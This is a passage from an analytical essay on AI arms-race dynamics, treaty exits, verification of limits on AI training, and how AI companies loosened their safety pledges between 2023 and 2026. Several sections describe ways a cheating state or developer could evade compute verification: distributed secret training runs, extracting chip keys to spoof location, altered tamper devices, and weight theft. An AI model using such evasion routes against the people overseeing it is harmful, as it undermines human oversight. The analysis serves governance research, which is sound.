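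Schmidt cites earlier work by the same two researchers for the claim that one exit makes others more likely. That can be true even if exits usually have no followers, because a very small risk can double and still be small. It also seems to matter who leaves. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that the departure of founding members can lead others to leave. Their separate analysis of 532 organisations found that withdrawals do not generally cause an organisation to end, but that founders' withdrawals can hasten its end. Anthropic was a founder of sorts among companies with safety frameworks, though those companies never formed an organisation.

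The dataset excludes treaties without a permanent secretariat, such as New START, so it contains almost nothing about arms limits. About two-thirds of the withdrawals it covers were attempts to negotiate changes, and about half of the countries that left later returned. Members have reason to wait if they expect a country to come back, but an AI competitor might fear that it would lose the lead by waiting.

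Even complete records would contain few relevant cases. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, the broadest of the three counts, identifies over 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019 and reports that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones.

### Richardson's equation

In the 1930s the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described an arms race between two countries, A and B, with a pair of equations:

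change in A's arms = kB − aA + g

change in B's arms = lA − bB + h

A and B on the right-hand side are the two countries' current levels of arms. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how much the burden of its own arms slows its buildup. The constants g and h stand for grievance, which makes a country arm even if the other has no weapons.

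Suppose k and l are 0.4, a and b are 0.5, and g and h are 1. If each country has 10 units of arms, neither adds or removes any, because 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 0. Then suppose A leaves a treaty without building anything, and this raises B's grievance from 1 to 3. In the first round, B adds 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 + 3 = 2 units, and A adds none. In the second round, B adds 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 + 3 = 1 unit. A now faces 12 units, so it adds 0.4 × 12 − 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 0.8.

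After two rounds, A has 10.8 units and B has 13. If they continue, A settles at about 19 and B at about 21. A did not plan to arm when it left, but it ends up with nearly twice what it started with.

The race levels off because the combined effect of the reactions (k × l) is smaller than that of the burdens (a × b). If k and l were 0.6, both arsenals would grow without limit. In the model, a single purchase has only a temporary effect, unlike a lasting change in attitude. If A had bought five extra units once and neither side's grievance had changed, B would have armed for a while and then both would have drifted back to 10.

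To find out whether real countries behave like this, researchers estimate k and l from records of military spending. The results have been disappointing. In *Arms Race Modeling*, Majeski and Jones (1981) examined twelve pairs of spending records commonly described as arms races. They used a statistical test of causality, which roughly checks whether one country's past spending helps predict the other's next budget better than the other's own past spending does alone. In most pairs, the two countries' spending was independent.

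RAND's *Defense budget interactions revisited* (1977) re-estimated a model of American, Soviet and Chinese defence budgets with two statistical techniques. Neither gave estimates that could help the United States choose a strategy, and the report suggests modelling specific areas of military competition instead of whole budgets. RAND redid the work partly because the CIA had revised its estimates of Soviet spending. Analysts were trying to measure how the United States responded to that spending, but nobody outside the Soviet Union knew well how large it was.

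Rivals may still respond to each other despite these weak results, because a government can change what it buys while spending the same amount. Russia's glider, for example, would barely change its total military budget.

Two countries' budgets can rise together without a race. If each country raises spending by 5% a year, their budgets are perfectly correlated even if neither government is reacting to the other. Economic growth or a shared enemy can also push both up. A better test is whether an unusual rise in one budget, relative to its trend, regularly comes before an unusual rise in the other.

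Even that test can fail when governments plan ahead. If B expects A to build more next year and starts now, B's response comes first in the data and looks like the cause. *The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) discusses such expectations and whether the relationship between two countries stays stable over time. Instability is particularly a problem for studying exits, because an exit may change how strongly each side reacts. If it does, an estimate that pools the years before and after the exit would average two different relationships.

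Richardson's model also has only two sides. *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007) defines arms races as enduring rivalries between pairs of hostile powers. Frontier AI, by contrast, has several competing companies, and investors' enthusiasm can raise all their budgets at once.

### What people say when they hear about a rival

Survey experiments avoid some of these problems by giving randomly chosen groups different information and comparing their answers. The ones closest to our question concern AI weapons. *AI on the Battlefield?* reports that, in a survey of 2,500 people in the United States, telling respondents that rivals or allies were already developing lethal AI weapons raised their support for such weapons. Fear can't easily explain the effect of hearing about allies. People may also take other countries' behaviour as a sign that a weapon is acceptable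 or useful. If so, countries could abandon a commitment by following each other's example, without anyone feeling threatened.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had found something similar earlier. He said in a lecture, covered by The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that Americans' moral objections to autonomous weapons largely disappeared when they heard that adversaries were already developing them. In an older poll by the think tank Brookings, 30% of adult internet users supported developing AI for warfare, and 45% did if adversaries were already doing so. Even then, 25% were opposed and 30% didn't know.

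The kind of adversary may matter less than its behaviour. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support for autonomous weapons did not differ significantly between scenarios where the opponent was a terrorist group and those where it was an aggressive state.

All these questions are about a rival that is building or fighting. A rival that drops a commitment is free to build but may not do so, and people would probably react less strongly to that. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how much of the reaction would come from dropping the commitment alone.

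Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate tested the effect of news of an exit from the 2015 Paris climate agreement, in an experiment they describe in Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026). They told some people in Argentina that the United States had left the agreement and gave others only basic information about it. The news slightly reduced concern about the climate but had no meaningful effect on support for the agreement.

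People responded more to their own government. Both Argentines and Americans supported the agreement less when told that their own country might leave. Arias and Bassan-Nygate questioned some of the Americans again after President Trump announced the US exit in January 2025, and support among Republicans was 9.3 points lower than before. This comparison had no control group, so other events that winter may have contributed. Argentina also isn't a rival of the United States on climate, and it isn't immediately less safe when Americans burn more coal. The experiment is better evidence that exits don't easily spread through foreign public opinion than that rivals don't react.

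Recent surveys about AI have not examined how people respond when a rival drops a commitment to limit it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied the purpose of AI rules, who would make them and whether they would be national or international, but not whether another country had abandoned its own. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI and found much more support for these uses among those who saw AI as beneficial.

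In April 2026, most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Voters don't decide when companies start training runs, however. Respondents also only chose between two options, so the poll can't show whether news that China had dropped a commitment to limit AI would have changed their minds.

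### A race in the laboratory

Laboratory games measure choices that cost people money. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online to play companies developing a technology. In each round, paired players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize.

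Players who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned in the game if they had chosen Unsafe in any round. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, in the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They also predicted that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, and this prediction failed too. They then looked for patterns they had not specified in advance, and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing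 Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an Unsafe move by the opponent as after a Safe one.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, the further ahead a player was, the less likely they were to choose Unsafe next. This effect was only just statistically significant when the analysis included each player's first move, and not significant otherwise. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

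Even the stronger finding is a correlation, because nobody assigned the opponents' moves at random and each move depended on everything both players had done before. Two players who provoked each other early in the game would produce the same pattern as one player reacting to the other.

The game also leaves out the shared danger that makes AI races worrying, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. When both players chose Unsafe, each earned 2 points in that round, compared with 1 when both chose Safe. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides do worse when both race than when both hold back, so they have more to gain from agreeing to be careful than the players in this experiment did. These players also had no way to make or withdraw a promise.

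### An experiment on withdrawn AI pledges

No published study appears to have tested how rivals respond when an AI developer withdraws a pledge. Schmidt's method would be hard to apply because only about a dozen companies have comparable safety frameworks and most compete with one another, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

A laboratory game could test it more directly. Pairs of players would race for a prize, and every Unsafe move would raise the chance that both lose everything. Before starting, both would promise to play Safe. After a few rounds, the computer would release one randomly chosen player from the promise in half of the pairs and tell the other player. The experimenters would record the other player's next move, made before seeing whether the released player had sped up. Comparing these moves with those in the pairs where nobody was released would show the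 effect of the release alone.

If players know that the computer chose who was released from the promise, they learn nothing about that person's intentions, so the experiment would measure only the loss of assurance. To also measure what players infer from a withdrawal, the experimenters could let players decide whether to withdraw and randomly vary how much keeping the promise costs them. A third group could break the promise secretly and be exposed later, which would allow a comparison between withdrawing from a promise and breaking it.

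The experiment would need a fairly large sample. If half of the players would choose Unsafe anyway, detecting a rise to 60% from a single move would take nearly 400 pairs in each group, while Fernández Domingos and Han had 172 pairs in total. A survey version with AI company managers and officials who make such decisions would also help. Researchers could tell a random half of them that a competitor had dropped its pause pledge, keep the competitor's speed the same in both versions, and ask everyone whether they would bring forward a training run or a release. The answers would still be hypothetical, but they would concern speed, which the existing surveys do not measure.

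## How AI differs from weapons that can be counted

A battleship takes years to build and sits in a dock where people can photograph it. Outsiders could also count missile silos and nuclear explosions, and inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium while they had access. Lessons from those cases apply to AI only to the extent that a rival can see what the other side is doing and has time to respond. Both conditions are harder to meet with AI because developers can copy models, hide much of their training and use the same equipment for civilian and military work, and each year they need less computing to reach the same capability.

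### Copying a model

A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about a terabyte if its developer stores each one as one byte, and that fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours.

Someone who steals a model's weights by copying them leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, whereas a stolen missile would be missing from the owner's stock. Nobody can be sure of getting every copy back, whether the weights were stolen or a company published them for anyone to download. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the INF Treaty, and each could check that the other's were gone. A developer that left a commitment and published a dangerous model could not undo the release by rejoining.

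A copied AI model still needs hardware to run. A one-terabyte model just fits in the memory of one server with eight recent AI chips, which is enough for a small group of users, but serving millions of people takes large data centres. A thief therefore gets the capability at once but needs many chips to use it widely.

If one party dropped a commitment to limit AI, a rival could steal that party's new model and catch up in hours, without changing its own budget or training schedule. Companies take this danger seriously. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that his company delayed its next model in November 2026 mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

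### Hiding the work

Satellites can photograph a data centre's roof, cooling equipment and power lines, but the pictures don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller set of data, is even harder to detect because it can take a tiny fraction of the chips used for the original training.

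Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect cheaters to adapt to whatever rules exist. Without limits, developers would probably do their large training runs in a few big data centres. Under a ban, a cheating state could spread one run across many smaller sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, connected over a network.

As a rough estimate, suppose each chip at such a site performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about what a recent chip achieves in training. Then 5,000 chips would need about 230 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Ten such sites could do it together in just over three weeks if the distance between them didn't slow the work. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, each site would draw 7.5 megawatts, no more than many factories use.

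### Civilian and military uses

A battleship has no peaceful use, so a government that builds one shows that its purpose is military. A company that buys 100,000 AI chips may want them for chatbots, drug research or planning air strikes, and it can switch quickly between these uses. Similarly, a model that finds flaws in software can help its user repair them or exploit them.

This makes narrow rules hard to enforce. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the United States restricts sales of high-end chips to more than a dozen countries because the chips have military uses, and that the restrictions affect harmless uses too. They suggest that the United States could replace some of these bans with narrower rules if it could check what foreign buyers do with the chips.

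A state that leaves a limit on military AI might not need to build anything new. It could assign its companies' existing chips to military work, much as the United States could load stored warheads onto missiles it already has. A rival would have to judge the danger from the size of the other side's whole AI industry. But that industry grows for commercial reasons whether or not anyone leaves a commitment, so it would be hard to tell whether its growth was a response to an exit or ordinary investment.

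### Why a fixed cap loosens

Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so they need fewer operations to reach a given capability. If the number they need falls by a factor of r every year, then after t years a fixed cap of C operations will allow a model that would have taken C × rᵗ operations at the start.

The table uses a cap of 10²⁶ operations and two example rates of efficiency improvement, since nobody knows the exact rate. It also shows how many chips a developer would need to train the most capable model the cap first allowed, in the same eight months.

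| Years after the cap begins | Cap's effective size, threefold yearly gain | Chips needed for the original model | Cap's effective size, sixfold yearly gain | Chips needed for the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 3 times | 1,667 | 6 times | 833 |
| 2 | 9 times | 556 | 36 times | 139 |
| 3 | 27 times | 185 | 216 times | 23 |

After three years of sixfold annual gains, three servers could do what once took a data centre. Faster chips would reduce the number of servers further. But a cap might slow the gains, because researchers need large training runs to find out whether some new methods work at scale.

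Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, even if it were lower than what developers commonly use. Treaty members could keep the limit equally strict by cutting the cap every year, but they would all have to agree to each cut. A member could refuse without breaching or leaving the treaty, so the treaty could gradually stop limiting anything dangerous even if every member complied with it.

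### Counting chips, data centres and power

Large training runs still need thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to find, and many small ones linked by a network can work as one large one. Chips are also more directly tied than buildings to the activity that governments want to limit.

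Inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in. It would also miss chips that the owner had smuggled or never declared, including some sold before tracking began.

Servers around the world could instead estimate a chip's location from how quickly it replies to them. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre, so a chip that replies over fibre within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 km from the server. The method would reveal only a rough location, which governments may find easier to accept. But each chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

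Power use is another clue. A data centre that draws a gigawatt could run several hundred thousand advanced chips, and its power lines and cooling plant are hard to hide. A site with 5,000 chips is much easier to hide among other industry, and one with 23 would not stand out.

These counts show how much AI work a country could do. To find out whether the country is breaking a limit, inspectors also need to know how it is using the chips.

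### Six ways to check compliance

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually provide evidence of compliance on its own. Their working paper covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months. It therefore leaves out most fine-tuning and, as efficiency improves, would leave out a growing share of dangerous training.

| Layer | What it could detect | What it could miss | What it still needs |
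|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Work that differs from what the owner declared, using logs the chip keeps | Cheating through a hidden flaw in the chip | Tamper-proof chips and a way to check that each matches its design |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Work disguised to produce the expected traffic | Suitable taps and secure computers to analyse the data |
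| Sensors such as power meters | Chips doing more work than the owner declared | Fake programs that use the expected amount of power | Sensors, sealed enclosures and better estimates of normal power use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach known to someone willing to report it | A breach by a small, loyal group | Protection for those who report |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Staff who lie well | Access to the right people |
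| National intelligence | Hidden sites, intercepted messages and stolen documents | Whatever the other side hides well | Evidence that other countries can check |

The first three depend on what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. Its owner declares work that used 7 million of them, and inspectors confirm this by rerunning samples of it. The remaining 200,000 chip-hours are unexplained. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 28 million chip-hours at the speed assumed above, so the unexplained time is less than 1% of what a violation would need.

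That margin could disappear quickly. After three years of sixfold efficiency gains, a developer could train the same model in about 130,000 chip-hours, well within the chip time the inspectors had been willing to ignore. The inspectors would have to account for chips more and more precisely to offer the same assurance.

Rerunning the work also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They think it may be easier to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but restrict the data that enters or leaves each group. The chips could still answer users in text, but the groups couldn't exchange the much larger updates that a big training run needs. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code.

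Whistleblowing and interviews are closest to being ready, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress, and Scher and Thiergart thought most of their methods needed years of development. Both groups are still fairly optimistic. Scher and Thiergart think governments with enough political will could often make up for weak technology by giving inspectors more access. Baker and colleagues could outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified, though engineers have yet to build or test many of these solutions.

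### Guarantees built into hardware

The most ambitious proposal would attach a second processor to each AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The second processor could report what the chip has done or block forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

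In *Part III* of a series on these guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask how rivals could trust such a device. Each side would suspect the other of building in a hidden weakness. The two sides could design the device together and make each other justify every choice, or they could fit two processors, one from each side, and shut the chip down whenever the processors' outputs differed. The enclosure would be the hardest part to trust, because researchers understand physical defences less well than software and can't formally prove that such defences work.

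Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and examine some of the finished devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in a thousand very thoroughly. If a cheat slips 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that inspectors pick at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 5,000 altered devices it is over 99%, so this test alone would probably expose anyone preparing a secret data centre of that size.

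Hardware guarantees could make secret training much riskier while doing far less to stop someone from copying the trained model. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that altering a single device may be enough to steal a powerful model, and random testing would catch that device only once in a thousand attempts.

### Limiting a measured score

A limit on what models can do would not loosen the way a compute cap does. Some companies already have capability thresholds in their safety policies, but these differ so much that outsiders struggle to check whether a company has crossed one, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

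In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. As the model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The more probability it gives to the tokens that actually follow, the lower its perplexity. OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. If the logarithm is natural, a score of 0.91 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 40% on average (a geometric mean), and 0.7 means about 50%.

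OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI saw major new capabilities in mathematics and cybersecurity in models that scored below 0.8. Pachocki expects more between 0.7 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring their models. They would then set further limits in the same way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, according to Reuters's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

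Such a limit would not loosen when developers found ways to reach the same score with fewer operations. Pachocki listed several other weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* sets out. Developers use different training data and different test texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any particular task, and nobody knows how low it can go. As models approach that floor, small improvements in the score could bring large gains in capability.

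Perplexity's most serious weakness is that it leaves out much of what developers do after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to reason step by step. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores in OpenAI's own data, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit that allowed only slightly better prediction than GPT-4's would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years. This is probably why Pachocki wants other measurements too.

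Developers would also have to report their scores honestly or let outsiders measure them. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. He thought publishing them was still worthwhile, but a government might disagree when the figures describe a military model.

### Inspections that reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states often reject arms limits because of what inspectors would learn. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. Sometimes no level of inspection does both. They find this problem in the arms races between the world wars, the Cold War rivalry and the search for Iraq's banned weapons in the 1990s. Iraq complained that inspectors were spying on Saddam Hussein's security, and American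 officials later told reporters that US intelligence had used the inspections for this.

Inspecting AI could give away more than counting warheads does, because an inspector with full access to a model could leave with a copy. Even without the model, the training code and data could help a rival catch up. This is why Baker and colleagues put so much effort into methods that would check a developer's claims without revealing the developer's secrets to the inspector.

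In *Dual Use Deception*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) argue that the problem depends on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and on how widely the technology has spread through a country's armed forces and economy. If the uses are easy to tell apart, inspectors don't need to see much. If the uses are hard to tell apart but the technology is confined to a few places, as with uranium enrichment, inspectors can examine those places closely without learning much else. Agreement is hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspectors would need deep access to much of the country.

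AI models are close to that hardest case, and get closer as more armies and companies adopt them. The most advanced chips are easier to control because they come from a few factories and sit mostly in large data centres. Vaynman and Volpe's argument therefore supports limits on large-scale computing more than limits on particular uses of AI, at least while dangerous models need many chips.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

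The closest precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. It banned biological weapons but allowed research on dangerous germs for vaccines and other peaceful purposes. It had no inspection system. The United States had already given up its own programme in 1969.

The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to develop medicines and vaccines and did produce some. The equipment for growing bacteria looks much the same whether the product is a vaccine or a weapon, so satellite pictures of the buildings proved little.

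In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident with a weapon, but some outside scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and nobody could inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. By then the Soviet head start had lasted at least 14 years. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

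After Pasechnik's account, the United States and Britain privately pressed the Soviet leadership to stop making biological weapons, but did not start making them again themselves. The United States had increased its spending on biological defence in the 1980s, but it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and little use for germs that could infect its own troops. A rival that uncovers an AI breach may have stronger reasons to copy it, because a more capable model also has great commercial value.

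Many Soviet officials thought that the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 was a trick. Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he believed the United States had a secret programme until he visited its former weapons sites in December 1991 and found nothing. The American decision to stop gave the Soviet Union little reassurance because nobody could show Soviet officials that it was real.

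Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected a draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose its biological defences and its drug companies' secrets. It also doubted that inspections would catch cheats. Both concerns apply to AI, where the strongest models belong to private companies and contain most of what a competitor would want to know.

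### Notice and head start

A member openly leaving an AI treaty would first give formal notice. Finke found that earlier agreements mostly set terms for a member that wants to leave, rather than for ending the agreement once everyone agrees that the danger has passed. Several let a member leave only if it names "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk. A similar rule in an AI treaty would give rivals an official reason to study, though not necessarily the true one.

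| Agreement | Notice required |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months |
| Paris climate agreement | 12 months |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months |
| Finke's proposed AI agreement | 4 months |
| New START | 3 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months |

Finke's survey gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X of the treaty requires three.

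Finke bases the four months on how fast a country can build a data centre. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, gets enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members need enough time to withdraw and stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but a developer has completed at least one frontier data centre in about four, so Finke uses the shorter time. He would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider could develop frontier AI.

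Four months' notice is more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires and less than the ABM Treaty required. But a rival's warning also includes the time the departing country needs to build what the treaty had banned. The United States deployed its first interceptor more than two years after giving notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty, which gave Russia time to watch and plan.

An AI developer may already own everything it needs to exceed a limit. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁶ operations and a country with 100,000 chips leaves it. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could complete a run ten times the cap in 116 days. If the country gave four months' notice before starting, a rival would have about eight months between the announcement and the finished model. Without notice, the rival would have about four.

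The departing member could also use the notice period to prepare, as Japan did when it designed battleships before the naval limits ended. It could collect data, write the code, test it on small models and order more chips. Finke sees a similar danger in agreements with a fixed end date, because developers who expect no renewal would prepare for the limits to end. Members could forbid some of this preparation, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect than a large training run.

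Finke estimates that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If these estimates are right, four months' notice is shorter than the usual American lead. If China left openly, the United States would probably still be ahead when the notice period ended. If the United States left, China would have four months to prepare but would still start from behind.

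An agreement could narrow the gap between rivals, because a cap would hold back the leader first and the other side might catch up while both were complying. The gap could also vanish if someone stole the leader's model weights. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Those controls may protect the American lead in computing, but not a model that someone has already copied.

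If a country that is seven months behind can breach an AI agreement by training models in secret for eight months before anyone notices, it could catch up or even take the lead before its rival responds. So how quickly a breach must be detected for the agreement to hold depends partly on how close the rivals are, as well as on how patient they are in the repeated game.

The design of the agreement also affects how much the first party can gain by leaving. Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements in which chips only provide evidence of how they are used from agreements in which chips enforce the rules. A country that left the first kind could turn all its chips to forbidden work at once. A country that left the second kind would first have to defeat the controls or replace the chips, which would give its rivals more time to respond. In Aarne and Petrie's model, an agreement is more stable when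 the first defector gains less, which favours enforcement. But states may refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could help switch off.

### What an exit would tell a rival

Verification also affects how much a rival learns from an exit. In the assurance game, a rival holds back if it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that the other side is holding back too. Suppose nobody can check an AI promise and the rival puts that chance at 50%, so it is already racing. If the other side then leaves openly and the rival lowers its estimate to 30%, it keeps racing.

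Suppose good inspections had raised the chance to 95%. The rival would have held back, then raced once the chance fell to 30%. Dropping the commitment would probably also end the inspections, and the rival might then prepare for the worst case, as the United States did during the missile scare of the late 1950s.

Secrecy can therefore make rivals speed up before anyone leaves a commitment, and an open exit may not speed them up much more. Better verification would make restraint possible where it isn't now, but it would also make the end of that restraint more alarming. An agreement could reduce that alarm by letting inspectors stay through the notice period and for some months afterwards, so that rivals could respond to what the departing party was building rather than to what it might be hiding.

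## How AI companies loosened their pledges, 2023 to 2026

AI companies publish their safety policies, so competitors can compare the old and new wording on the day a new version appears, without needing inspectors. The wording shows when each company loosened its commitments, but not whether it trained any model sooner.

### Conditions about competitors

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler, Freund and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks. At least six of them, all companies, had said or implied that their safeguards might depend on other developers' models. The study comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit.

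| Date | Company | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | It might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", in consultation with governments |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
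| February 2025 | Meta | A model would reach its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe could not happen without that particular model |
| February 2025 | Microsoft and Amazon | They would judge a model by the danger it added to that of tools already available |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It might adjust its safeguards if another developer had an equally dangerous model without comparable ones |
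| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | It removed the February sentence, but might still relax security for a model no more capable than public ones with weaker security |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It dropped its general promise to pause and made some future delays depend on competitors |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their conditions to frameworks that had none. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon included theirs in their first frameworks, so they had no earlier framework to loosen. Their wording is also less direct. Microsoft mentions models whose weights anyone can download, while Amazon refers only to public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

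Four of the companies published their safety frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris AI summit. At the previous summit, in Seoul in May 2024, these companies and others had promised to publish frameworks before the Paris one, so the timing doesn't show that they were reacting to one another.

Companies also loosened their policies for reasons unrelated to competitors. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted finishing a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed tests. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard, which no longer required the company to protect model weights from any sophisticated insider. Anthropic argued that such insiders added little to the dangers the standard addressed. Eight days after the change, it announced that it was applying the standard.

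### How a competitor clause works

A competitor clause relies on marginal risk, the danger a model adds compared with some baseline. The baseline can be a world without AI or the company's previous model, but in these clauses it is a competitor's model.

Suppose a company has strict safeguards on a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak ones. Before loosening its own safeguards, the company has to reach three conclusions:

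1. The competitor's model has passed the same danger threshold.
2. The competitor's safeguards really are weaker.
3. Loosening its own safeguards would add little to the total risk.

OpenAI would also have to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change and share information to support it, and it promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's clause of October 2024 set no such minimum for safeguards, but to use it Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and make a serious case to the US government for regulation. The clause also allowed Anthropic to act when a competitor was only about to pass a threshold, before anyone outside could have tested the competitor's model.

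The companies' defence is that strict safeguards at one company achieve little if an equally capable model elsewhere lacks them, because someone who wants help with a weapon can use the other model. Anthropic said that the risk it added in such a case would be small, and OpenAI said that the competitor's conduct would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Google DeepMind said that some precautions have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Safeguards also take money and time, which a company could spend without making anyone safer.

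Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable but doubt that a company could reliably establish any of the three points. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not say for certain whether its own model had passed the threshold for stronger protections. It would know even less about a competitor's model, and competitors keep some of their safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure may also overrate its own precautions and underrate those of other companies.

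The third conclusion can be wrong even if the company has judged its competitor correctly. A would-be attacker may not know the less protected model exists, or may find it hard to run. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone.

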